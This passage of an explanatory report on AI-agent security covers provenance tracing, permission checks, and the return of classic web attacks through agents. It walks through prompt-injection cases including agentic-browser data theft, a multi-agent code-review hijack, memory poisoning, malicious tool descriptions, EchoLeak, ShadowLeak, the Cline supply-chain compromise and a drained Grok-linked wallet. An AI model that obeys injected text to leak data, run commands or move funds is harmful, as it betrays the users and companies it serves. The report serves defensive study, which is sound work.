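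*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, represents such a record as a graph. Some nodes are pieces of material, such as a user's request, a retrieved document, a note from memory or the details in a tool call. Others are events, such as a retrieval or a reasoning step. The links have types, so the graph can distinguish, for example, a document that supports a claim from one that contradicts it.

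For the unwanted refund, the agent program would record that the employee's request started the task, that a tool call then fetched the ticket, and that the ticket's text was in the context when the model produced the refund call. It would also record that the order number in the call matched the one in the ticket. An investigator could use these records to trace the refund back to the ticket and the account that submitted it.

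The agent program can record most of these links with certainty, because it does the fetching and assembling itself. It cannot observe the link inside the model between a sentence in the ticket and the decision to issue a refund. A cautious designer can assume that the ticket influences everything the model produces after reading it. This assumption flags the hostile refund, but it also flags the harmless change of address, and before long it flags nearly everything the agent does.

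Alternatively, the shop can estimate the influence, for instance by rerunning the step without the ticket and checking whether the refund call still appears. This takes extra runs and gives only a probability, since a model's output can vary between runs. An inferred link deserves less confidence than one the software logged as it happened. Wang and colleagues account for this difference with an attribute in their framework for how each record arose.

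The survey also distinguishes influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false note in memory can cause an action it doesn't justify. In the shop, a photograph of the cracked lid supports the refund, while a planted instruction influences the refund but gives no evidence for it. Permission is a separate question, because the customer can't approve her own refund even if the lid really is cracked.

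Provenance therefore narrows the search but can't show whether the employee authorised the refund. The ticket influenced the refund in both scenarios, if only by supplying the order number, but the employee authorised it in only one. To distinguish them, the record also has to include what the employee asked for and had the power to grant.

Wang and colleagues find the existing work incomplete. Few systems record detailed provenance and support several uses of it, so a trace built for debugging may not help block or undo a payment. None of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance, so nobody has a good measure of how often a trace would lead from a bad refund to the right ticket. The work they review also includes little on traces that reveal tampering. This gap is serious because an agent with broad permissions may be able to rewrite the log that an investigator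 relies on.

These findings apply only to works found by following citations outward from fifteen starting points, so a more complete system may exist elsewhere. The finding about combined uses is the least certain, because the table it is based on lists only each system's main purpose.

Detailed traces can also expose private information. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked their agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A trace detailed enough to explain the agent's choice of flight would contain much of that information. r00t4dog suggests masking sensitive text, restricting access and limiting how long a company keeps it. Goli would keep the fullest records only for agents that can do serious damage, which seems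 sensible for a shop whose agent mostly summarises customer complaints.

### What a permission check can do without any of this

A fixed permission check doesn't need access to the model's reasoning. Neely gives the example of AI Passport, which the software company ServiceNow launched in October 2026 to keep an agent's limits outside the model. In the company's demonstration, an agent with permission to process refunds under $25 processed an $18 refund. The check compares two numbers, so it works equally well if the model's reasoning is mistaken, misleading or impossible to read, and an attacker could not raise the limit by controlling what the model writes.

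This is a tool gate, a fixed check that decides whether a tool call may take effect. Because of such checks, the first premise of the argument is not dangerous on its own. Goli similarly wants a separate policy layer, rather than the model, to make and record each authorisation decision.

The $25 limit would allow the $20 refund whether or not it came from an attack, so it reduces the loss but doesn't identify the attack. If the shop also made the employee confirm each refund on a separate screen, it could usually tell a legitimate refund from an attack, because the confirmation gives it information from outside the model.

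A check on single actions can also miss harm that builds up. Lotfi and Karim describe an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of a public-safety service. Each change passes its local check, but the service eventually misses its required recovery time, even with no attacker involved. The equivalent in the shop would be a long run of small refunds, each within the limit. A cap on the daily total would catch that without access to the model's reasoning, but somebody has to think of the cap in advance and decide how high to set it.

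Permissions can also go out of date. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets relies on authorisation decisions made at start-up when it should check each request separately. After an attacker compromises one of the agent's components, those old decisions still allow access to sensitive account functions.

Fixed checks can verify the least when the agent's action is to write something. They can confirm that the agent may email this customer and that the address matches the one on her account, but not that the lid was cracked or that the summary on the employee's screen fairly represents what the customer wrote.

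## Which older attacks on applications return through agents?

Text that an agent writes can do harm even when it is accurate, because other software may run it. The shop's summary may appear on a web page, where the employee's browser interprets it. Other agents write database queries or operating system commands. Web developers have long known to check a stranger's text before it reaches a browser, database or operating system, but the same text can go unchecked if it arrives through the company's own agent.

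Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, follow eight kinds of web attack along this route. They find that the weakness is usually in a later component that runs whatever it receives, rather than in the model. The model gives outsiders a way to influence what that component receives. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate its output before passing it on.

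| Attack | Boundary it crosses in ordinary software | Usual fix | How an agent reopens the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | From one person's text to code in another person's browser | Encode the text so that the browser only displays it | The site displays the model's reply without encoding it |
| Cross-site request forgery | From a hostile site to the user's logged-in session on another site | Require an unpredictable token and check which site sent the request | The agent makes the request itself, from inside the session |
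| SQL injection | From a value to the database command around it | Use parameterised queries | The model writes the command as well as the values |
| Command injection | From a value to a command for the operating system | Keep values separate from commands and allow only listed commands | A tool runs text that the model supplied |
| Broken access control | From one user's records to another's | Check every request against that user's own rights | The request arrives under the agent's account |

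### Scripts in the model's reply

A browser's same-origin policy stops a page on one site from reading data on another. Cross-site scripting gets around this by placing a script in the trusted site's pages, where it runs in the session of whoever views them. In the reflected form, the site returns the script immediately in its response, typically after the victim follows a malicious link. In the stored form, the site saves the script and serves it to later visitors. The main fix is encoding, which replaces the characters that would start code with harmless equivalents. Many sites also set a policy that limits which scripts a page may run.

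Suppose the shop encodes customers' messages on its ticket page, but the panel beside them accepts formatted text from the agent. If the model copies a script from the ticket into its summary, the script runs in the employee's session. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a similar case from 2024, in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger got the model behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's chat service to include a script in its reply. The chat page ran the script, which could then access the data that kept the user logged in. A site that saved such a reply as a report or a comment would have the stored form of the problem.

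McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) argue in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that combining prompt injection with older web attacks systematically evades existing defences. They work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection, and they ran no tests for the survey. They concede that few studies measure how often such combinations succeed in real attacks. Their explanation is plausible, though. Filters examine what users submit, while some sites list the model's output as trusted.

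That describes a check in the wrong place, which is a smaller problem than a check that no longer works. A browser displays encoded text as text no matter who wrote it, so encoding the summary would protect the employee even if the model behaved badly. Protection is harder if the summary needs links or other formatting, because the site must then allow some code and remove the rest, but web developers already face this problem with comments and forum posts.

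### Requests from inside a session

A browser normally attaches the user's login cookie to each request it sends to a site. In cross-site request forgery, a page on a hostile site makes the browser send a request to another site where the user is logged in, such as a shop. The cookie makes the request look like the user's own, so it could change their delivery address while they read the hostile page. Sites prevent this by putting an unpredictable token in their own forms, checking where requests come from and restricting when browsers send the cookie.

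These defences work only if a hostile page cannot operate the real form from outside. An agent working in the user's browser can open that form and submit it with its token, so the request passes all the server's checks.

An attacker can also aim a forged request at the agent. In a scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed by analogy with documented cases, a hostile page uses an ordinary forged request to write a false payment detail into an assistant's memory. In a later session, the assistant retrieves the detail and treats it as the user's own information. The old defences against forged requests would work if developers applied them to the memory service, but developers may not think a memory needs them.

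In June, Microsoft (2026) described a flaw of this kind in AutoGen Studio, a research tool for prototyping agents. A developer's agent opened a hostile web page, and the page connected to AutoGen Studio's control service on the same computer. The service then started whatever program the page had named, under the developer's account. It was supposed to refuse pages from other sites, but according to Microsoft the check failed because the agent's browser was local. That explanation seems incomplete, since a browser normally reports which site a page came from, whatever machine it runs on. The service also had no login check, because the general login code skipped it on the assumption that the service would do its own.

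Once the agent had opened the page, the page's script carried out the rest of the attack without the model having to follow any instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. The maintainers fixed the flaw before the affected code reached a published package, so it exposed only developers who had built the tool from source during a limited period.

### The Trail of Bits study of agentic browsers

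Scripting and request forgery both return in agentic browsers, which have a built-in agent that can read pages and act on them. The fullest account is Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, in which the security company reports attacks on several such products. It divides a typical agentic browser into four trust zones:

- **Chat context:** the parts of the agent on the user's side, including the conversation history and the agent's local state.
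- **Third-party servers:** the agent's server side, mainly the model when another company runs it. Data sent there leaves the user's control.
- **Browsing origins:** the websites the user visits. Each is a separate zone with its own private data, and the same-origin policy should keep them apart.
- **External network:** the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and malicious documents.

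Each of the agent's tools moves data between zones. Fetching a page brings outside text into the chat, and filling in a form carries text from the chat to a website. Trail of Bits groups the unwanted movements into four classes. *Injection* brings untrusted material from the external network into the chat context. *Context in* brings a user's sensitive data from a website into the chat, and from there to the company running the model. *Reverse context in* uses material from the chat to change something in the user's browsing, such as which account is logged in. *Context out* sends data from the chat to the external network, where an attacker can observe it.

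The harm depended on which of these an attacker could combine:

| Violations | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Injection | Told the user that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommended an invented company |
| Injection and reverse context in | Silently logged the user into an account that the attacker controlled |
| Injection and reverse context in | Added unwanted sites to the user's browsing history |
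| Injection and context out | Sent information from the conversation to the attacker |
| Injection and context out | Sent contact names or parts of messages from the user's Instagram account, after the attacker had sent a direct message |
| Injection, context in and context out | Fetched private data from another site where the user was logged in, and sent it to the attacker |
| Injection, context in and context out | Worked out the user's location from personalised search results, and sent it to the attacker |

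In several of these tests, the user had only asked for a summary. The silent login stole nothing by itself, but it put the user in the attacker's account, where she might type private information because she believed the account was her own.

Trail of Bits likens the false answers and the leaked conversation to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a site fails to separate data from code and a script acts with access to whatever is on the page. Similarly, the model fails to separate data from instructions, and the injected text influences an agent with access to whatever is in the chat. The Instagram case resembles stored cross-site scripting because the hostile text is already on a legitimate site that displays other people's messages. The company says the same could happen on any such site, including LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia.

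Trail of Bits compares the theft from another site to request forgery because the agent automatically reuses the user's cookies. An instruction from one site makes the agent send a request to another under the user's login. Trail of Bits calls this "functionally identical" to the older attack, but it is worse in one respect because the agent reads the reply and can pass it on. In ordinary request forgery, the same-origin policy normally prevents the hostile page from reading the reply.

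The comparison is also inexact, because a browser runs a script every time, while a model may ignore an injected instruction. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and it names no products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so readers can't use the study to estimate how often a current model would fail. The study does show that the paths between zones existed in working products and that an attacker could use several of them together with one injected text. Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the browser software they are built on, which leaves them open to conventional attacks as well.

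### Queries the model writes

Parameterised queries work only if a developer has fixed the command in advance. Some agents let staff ask a database questions no developer anticipated, so the model writes the whole query. An attacker who influences the model can then influence the command itself, without having to break out of a value. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for all database operations involving model output. These still protect the values, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that they are not enough when the model composes the query's structure. The two would add a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a program that parses each query and rejects destructive ones.

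*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro et al., 2023), an early demonstration, found that web applications built with LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software, were highly susceptible to such attacks. In one case, a chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so an outsider who could only chat indirectly had the same access. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian later tried similar techniques on newer models, in April 2026, without success, although they did not refine their attempts.

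Other tests are less reassuring. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined six agents that analyse company databases. One of their fourteen attacks placed hostile SQL in stored data, where the agent would come across it during ordinary analysis. They made 25 tries on each system, using five versions of the attack on five databases. On DB-GPT, an open-source agent, the attack had some unauthorised effect in 24% of tries with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash as the model, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. It had such an effect in 24% of tries on Google's BigQuery agent and in none on Databricks' agent.

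An "unauthorised effect" could be as minor as one improper response, so these rates don't measure how often data was stolen. The samples are also small. Even if the 25 tries were independent, Databricks' perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of such effects of up to about 11%. When its agent refused, it often cited the policy it had to follow, which suggests that persistent instructions helped. However, a database account without the relevant permissions would be a more reliable safeguard.

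Attackers can also exploit SQL injection flaws through an agent. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built two versions of an investment assistant, one with the agent framework CrewAI and the other with AutoGen. The researchers steered the assistant into using a tool with a SQL injection flaw to extract other customers' transaction histories, and the attack worked on both versions. A parameterised query inside the tool would have fully fixed the flaw, because the model supplied only a value for the query.

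### Commands that reach the operating system

Command injection works like SQL injection, except that the attacker's text ends up in a command to the operating system. For example, a program might convert an uploaded picture by pasting its file name into a command that runs another program, and an attacker could choose a name that adds a second command. The usual fix is to pass the name separately or to avoid the command line. This is harder with agents, because developers often give them a tool whose purpose is to run commands.

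MS-Agent, a framework from the ModelScope project, has a tool that runs shell commands. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), a vulnerability notice from March, reports that the tool relies on a list of forbidden patterns that an attacker can evade. Someone who controls a document that the agent is summarising could therefore run commands with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process. The centre notified ModelScope in January but had received no patch or statement by the time it published the notice. It recommends replacing the forbidden patterns with a strict list of permitted commands, and strengthening isolation.

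In May, Microsoft (2026) reported two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. For the first, its researchers built an agent that searched for hotels. The search tool inserted the city name the model supplied into a line of code and ran that line. The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added a blocklist, but the researchers got past it and started a program on the agent's host machine with a single prompt. The fix permits only listed operations and adds further restrictions.

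The other Semantic Kernel flaw involved a sandbox, an isolated cloud machine where the agent could run code safely. The developers had accidentally given the model a function that copied files from the sandbox to the host, with no limit on where it saved them. An attacker who manipulated the model could use the function to place a program on the host that would run at the next sign-in. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on file locations for developers who call it themselves. Microsoft compares both flaws to those in early web applications that passed input directly into SQL queries, and argues that developers should treat any tool setting the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it.

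McHugh and colleagues cite an earlier entry in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, CVE-2024-5565, for Vanna.AI, a tool that turns questions into database queries. The SQL and Python written by its model could let an attacker run code on the machine.

CVE-2025-5277 shows how an agent extends an attacker's reach. It is a flaw in a tool server for managing Amazon's cloud services. The server often runs on a developer's own machine, which outsiders usually cannot connect to, so in earlier software the flaw might have been of little use to them. But a coding assistant can connect to the server, and an outsider can influence the assistant through a file in a shared code repository, according to a report by the security company Snyk that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount. The server then runs the attacker's command with access to whatever cloud accounts the developer has configured.

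None of these reports describes an actual victim, but they show that the damage depended on conventional engineering faults and that conventional isolation limited it. Wang and colleagues recorded how far the effects spread in 150 hijacking tests on each of four open-source agents. DB-GPT ran code inside a container, a form of sandbox, and no attack on it reached the host. On the other three agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of the attacks reached the host.

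### Records that belong to someone else

Attackers can exploit broken access control without writing any code. A customer viewing her own order changes the order number in the web address, and the server shows her someone else's order because it never checks who owns it. The simple fix is to have the server check, on every request, that the logged-in user is allowed to access that record.

An agent can bypass an application's check on who may see a record if it requests the record under its own account. Sumit Shah published a case in 2025, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarise, in which a shop's public chatbot looked up any order whose number it received. The lookup did not check whether the person chatting owned the order or was even logged in, and the order numbers followed a predictable pattern. The chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses.

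Unit 42 found the same weakness in its investment assistant, using only another customer's transaction number. The request showed no sign of malice, so the researchers consider such attacks difficult to detect. They recommend content filters against their other attacks, but the only remedy they list for this one is testing the tool. An attacker may therefore not need prompt injection, because the model is doing what it normally does for customers.

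Wang and colleagues describe a version of the problem in company databases. Many data agents connect through one shared account, as the web shop's server does, and that account can read more than most employees are allowed to. Even correct permissions on each query may not be enough. In their example, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North, which has only one taxpayer. Both totals are permitted, but subtracting one from the other reveals that person's tax. Database specialists have known about this risk for decades. An agent makes the attack easier because it can plan and combine the queries itself from a single request. In the researchers' tests, this automated form succeeded 4% of the time on Databricks and 12% on BigQuery.

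Some internal services accept any request from the same machine or network, on the assumption that outsiders cannot connect. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server on the inside to make the request. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant to measure how readily models would do this. Its only tool fetched web addresses, and the same machine ran an administrative service without a login. In April 2026, they tried each attack ten times on each of seven models.

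| Model | Revealed user records | Changed or deleted data | Followed a planted review despite stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
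| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The middle two columns show results for direct chat requests under ordinary instructions. Stricter instructions, which listed the permitted addresses, stopped every direct attack. They had mixed effects on the review that an attacker had planted for another user's agent to read. GPT-oss went from following it five times in ten to never, but Llama went from six times in ten to every time.

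GPT-5.2 never failed the ticket test, but it failed 48% of the time on DB-GPT. The two tests differ in almost everything, including the agent program, the form of the attack and the definition of success. The ten attempts in the ticket test were also not independent, because each attack was repeated within a single conversation and a model that had refused once could see its own refusal. The ticket test therefore gives little evidence of how GPT-5.2 behaves as a database analyst. Requiring a login for the administrative service, by contrast, would have stopped all seven models.

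### Were these attacks ever confined to one application?

These attacks exploited flaws in the application layer, but the harm could spread beyond it even before agents. Some warnings about agents describe the attacks as "once confined to the application layer", which is accurate only for the location of the flaws.

In October 2005 Samy Kamkar launched a stored cross-site scripting attack on MySpace, then a leading social network, by putting a script in his profile. People who viewed the profile while logged in unknowingly added him as a friend and copied the script into their own profiles, where it ran for the next visitors. Within a day it had spread to about a million profiles.

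SQL injection has also given attackers access to much more than the database behind a website. In 2009 US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez over the theft of more than 130 million payment card numbers. According to the indictment, his group used SQL injection to get into the networks of companies including Heartland, a payment processor. Command injection is even less confined, since a successful attacker can immediately run commands on the server.

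Agents weaken the limits that contained these older attacks. Kamkar's script spread quickly but stayed on MySpace, because the same-origin policy kept it out of its victims' email and bank accounts. A group like Gonzalez's could get beyond the web application, but then had to search the company's network for something valuable. An agent may already hold credentials for the email, the customer database and the payment system. In the Trail of Bits tests, one hostile page was enough to get data from a different site, with no further break-in.

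Agents also accept hostile input in more forms. An attacker once had to find a form field or web address that led to a flawed component. Now the attacker may reach it through a PDF, a direct message, a product review or a file in a code repository, even if it is in a service that outsiders could never contact directly.

Data passing through an agent also has less structure to check. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, contrast agents with traditional software, where programming languages, data types and access controls regulate how data moves. In an agent, text from any untrusted source can influence any output, including the next tool call. The shop's web form can reject a quantity that is not a whole number, but there is no comparable rule for checking the text of a complaint about a kettle.

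The attacker loses some reliability in exchange. Kamkar's script did the same thing in each vulnerable browser, but an injected instruction may work on one model and fail on the next, or work only once in several tries. How far an attack on an agent gets therefore depends on how many of the later steps also succeed.

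## How does one hostile input travel through a whole workflow?

An attacker who sends the kitchenware shop a hostile ticket controls only the ticket. The attack relies on the shop's own software to fetch the text, carry out the model's request and present a valid credential. The full path has six stages, but an attack can do harm without completing all of them.

| Stage | What happens in the shop | Boundary crossed | Check that is absent |
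|---|---|---|---|
| Text enters the context | The agent program fetches the ticket | From an outsider to the model's input | The agent keeps all its permissions after reading a stranger's text |
| The text alters a decision | The model decides to issue a refund | From information to instruction | Nothing outside the model separates the customer's wishes from the employee's |
| The decision becomes a tool call | The model writes a refund request | From text to an operation that software will run | The agent program never compares the request with the employee's task |
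| The agent's credential goes with the call | The agent program sends the request under the shop's account | From the customer's authority to the shop's | The refund system confirms the account but not who wanted the refund |
| A connected system changes | The refund system pays | From the agent to the shop's money | No limit or human confirmation applies |
| The agent stores text and rereads it | The agent saves a note that this customer qualifies for refunds | From one session to later ones | Nobody records that the note came from a customer |

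The attacker's words matter mainly in the first two stages. After that, the workflow may carry only an order number and an amount, so a later filter for suspicious language would find nothing. The authority behind the request also grows, and by the fourth stage the workflow is acting on the customer's text with the shop's authority to pay refunds. Chen and colleagues describe authority as changing form at each step from user to model to tool to machine, and say nobody can be sure that it still matches what the user meant.

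Stopping the attack at one stage may leave its effects in place at another. If a cap blocks the refund, the agent may still save the false note, and a later session will start from that note.

Researchers have demonstrated each of these stages somewhere, but separate demonstrations do not prove that the stages work together as one long attack. To avoid that inference, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) ranks evidence from controlled experiments at the lowest level, to weaknesses in real products, to confirmed harm outside the laboratory. By this standard, a chain built only from laboratory results remains hypothetical until somebody observes all of it.

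### A code-review workflow with four agents

Reiner (2025), in *Agents Under Attack*, followed hostile text through most of this path for the security company CyberArk. The target was a demonstration system that automatically reviews and repairs a company's code. The code is in repositories, which are project folders with a recorded history, on the hosting service GitHub. Four agents work in sequence:

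1. The code review agent reads newly changed code and lists where it breaks the company's policies.
2. The analysis agent receives the repositories with their issues, and picks which repository and which issues to fix.
3. The developer agent rewrites the code.
4. The commit agent saves the new code on a separate branch and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change.

The work is split among four agents partly so that a designer can give each only the permissions it needs. But the commit agent needs write access to every repository, because the system repairs all of them. Most people who work with the system have far less access. Reiner's attacker could add files only to a minor repository, such as the one for documentation.

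The review agent read the attacker's file as part of its normal work. Text from the file then influenced the analysis agent, which chose a repository that the attacker could not access. The later agents could start "repairs" there under the commit agent's credential. Reiner adds that a further injection could control what those repairs contained.

The workflow lacked a simple check. When the workflow begins, ordinary code can identify which repository each changed file came from. That code could have kept every issue attached to its own repository, so that a file in the documentation led only to changes in the documentation. Instead, CyberArk's system took the repository name from the model's output, and the software that ran next accepted it. Reiner recommends narrower permissions and fixed rules instead of model decisions wherever possible.

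A second attack used command injection to reach the server itself. The commit agent's model generated a name for each new branch, and the agent program pasted that name into a command for Git, the program that records changes to code. A hostile file influenced the name, which caused the server to run an additional command that the attacker had chosen.

The two attacks differ in when a person could have intervened. The change to the protected repository ended in a pull request, which a reviewer could still reject. The additional command ran while the agent was preparing the pull request, so rejecting the pull request would not have stopped it.

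The attacker could also do harm without leaving the minor repository. In one test, the review agent reported that flawed code had no issues. In other tests, the developer agent copied its private instructions into the code, or the review agent kept asking for another pass, which could use up the company's quota or prevent any repairs.

CyberArk designed the system to illustrate these attacks, and Reiner gives no success rates. The tests date from April 2025, so current models would probably ignore more of the hostile files. Better models would not fix the other two faults, a credential that covers every repository and a command assembled from unchecked text.

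### How memory carries an attack into later sessions

Reiner notes that all these attacks can persist if an agent has a memory, which preserves false details as readily as useful ones.

Suppose the hostile ticket leads the shop's agent to save a note that the customer has a standing arrangement for refunds. A week later, a different employee asks the agent for help with the same customer's next complaint. The agent program adds the note to the context, where it looks like something the agent established earlier. The employee may never see the original ticket, and deleting the ticket would not delete the note. The delay can also help the attacker, because an agent that could only summarise tickets in the first session may have permission to issue refunds by the second.

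Matsuoka reviews several experiments, which differ in how much access the attacker needs. In AgentPoison, researchers put hostile records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, and particular later queries retrieved them. In MINJA, the attacker had no direct access to the memory and added records by sending the agent queries. The attackers in a third study, on "sleeper" memories, needed only to place text in documents, web pages and code repositories. Assistants that read the text saved invented facts about their users.

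The sleeper study reports that one model saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. When a later session retrieved such a memory, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations. Multiplying these figures would not give the attack's overall success rate, because they leave out how often a later session retrieved the memory and because 99.8% is the highest result for a single model. Matsuoka reports that the rates for the complete attack depended strongly on the model and on the software managing its memory.

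All of this is laboratory evidence, and Matsuoka knows of no documented destructive outbreak in a production memory service. Still, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory.

Agents also store state in places not usually called memory. Coding agents, for example, read settings and instruction files when they start. In May 2026, according to Matsuoka, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It altered the settings of coding agents and editors so that its credential-stealing code ran again in later sessions. The malware was conventional and didn't need a model to follow an instruction, but it is a confirmed real-world case of an attacker using an agent's stored state to remain on a machine. Clearing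 the conversation history or replacing the model would not have removed the malware.

### Several services behind one decision

A hostile input can reach more systems when one agent has many tools. Developers once had to connect each agent to each service separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, replaces these connections with a common interface between the agent program and external tool servers. A server might give access to an email account, a database or a code repository. The agent program discovers what each server offers and calls it on the user's behalf. According to Chen and colleagues, public registries list tens of thousands of such servers, many written and distributed independently of the agents that use them.

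Descriptions of all the connected tools usually share one context, so text from any service can influence a call to any other. An agent that can read from and write to five services has 20 possible routes from one service to another, and with ten services it has 90. A company that approves each server separately has not examined those routes.

The danger can come from a tool's description as well as from the data it returns. Matsuoka recounts experiments by the security company Invariant Labs, which built a malicious tool to show this. The tool's description led an agent to read configuration files and login keys and pass them to the tool in an apparently harmless call. The tool couldn't access the files itself, so it relied on the model's access through other tools. In another experiment, a malicious server changed how the agent used a trusted email or workflow server.

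A tool's supplier can also replace a harmless description after the user has approved the tool, and the agent program may load the new one without asking again. The trust boundary here is between the supplier of one tool and the authority the user gave to another tool. A program could protect this boundary by showing users the full description and requiring their approval for any change.

Any agent with several tools has this problem, whether or not it uses MCP. A common interface may even help, because developers could use it to enforce permissions, record where data came from and keep audit logs in a standard way. Chen and colleagues make this point, but only as something the protocol layer could do in principle.

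### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-documented case of this kind in a widely used product. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security found an outsider could obtain some of that material by sending one email.

The outsider needed no account, and the employee did not have to click on anything. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with internal documents, and the email's text influenced the answer. The answer included a reference to outside content, and that reference contained confidential information. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it automatically requested the content, which sent the confidential information to the outsider.

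The researchers bypassed three safeguards that should have prevented this: a filter for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which sites the display could contact.

EchoLeak skips part of the path in the shop example. Copilot did not change any records and could not send email on its own. The data leaked because other software displayed Copilot's answer and fetched what the answer referred to. A tool gate that examined only Copilot's tool calls would have missed the leak. The workflow lacked a rule to stop an answer that draws on both an outsider's text and confidential files from causing any request to an outside address.

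Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers did not need to act.

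Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production AI system. That is true of the researchers' demonstration, but the attack has no known victims. Matsuoka places EchoLeak in the middle grade, as a real weakness in a real product.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hostile email led the agent to look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's address. The researchers who found the flaw reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025, and again nobody has identified a victim. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might not have seen it.

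### Two attacks with real victims in 2026

The clearest case of harm from 2026 started with a public form for reporting problems on GitHub. Cline, which makes a coding assistant that developers install on their own machines, says it set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort these reports, called "issues". Anyone with a GitHub account could submit one, and the agent that read it could run operating system commands.

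The agent worked in a temporary environment and could not change Cline's source code, so its permissions may have looked modest. But an issue submitted by a stranger could still lead, through the systems around the agent, to the credential that Cline used to publish its software. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the flaw to a combination of indirect prompt injection, poor separation of credentials and cache poisoning. In cache poisoning, one automated job leaves altered files in a shared store and a later job uses them. The store works like an agent's memory, except that ordinary software reads it.

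The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. Khan had tested it only on a copy of Cline's repository, according to a statement that the AI Incident Database quotes. Eight days after the disclosure, an unknown attacker used the flaw to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without agreeing to it.

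LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, but the number of affected machines may be lower because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Cline says that no user received malicious code and that nobody took user data. The first claim depends on what counts as malicious, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but its users normally choose to give it access to their computers. A less restrained attacker could have sent much more harmful software by the same route.

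Cline then revoked the stolen credential and removed the issue-sorting agent, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Cline also stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on npm, which would be worthwhile even if no AI were involved, because it leaves future attackers no permanent key to steal.

The other case involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and its account on the social network X. A separate service, Bankr, had automatically created a cryptocurrency wallet for that account, and Bankr's agent carried out its transactions. In May 2026, an attacker used a post on X to get Grok to write a reply that Bankr's agent treated as an order to transfer funds. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth $150,000–200,000. The OECD's summary is AI-generated,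 but BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives a similar figure.

Bankr's founder told BeInCrypto that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account alone controlled it. Anything Grok wrote in public could therefore count as the owner's instruction, even though strangers could influence what it wrote. The attacker unlocked the wallet's transfer functions by sending it a digital collectible, so an outsider also helped set its permissions. Bankr says about 80% of the funds have come back and the rest is in dispute, which leaves roughly $30,000–40,000 outstanding.

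Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July, in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, that a single phishing link could have let an attacker create malicious agents inside a company's ChatGPT workspace.

### Attempts by criminals, and the harm they have done

Most of the evidence from 2026 is of attempted attacks, because security companies can search the web for hostile instructions fairly easily, but it is much harder to find out whether any agent followed them.

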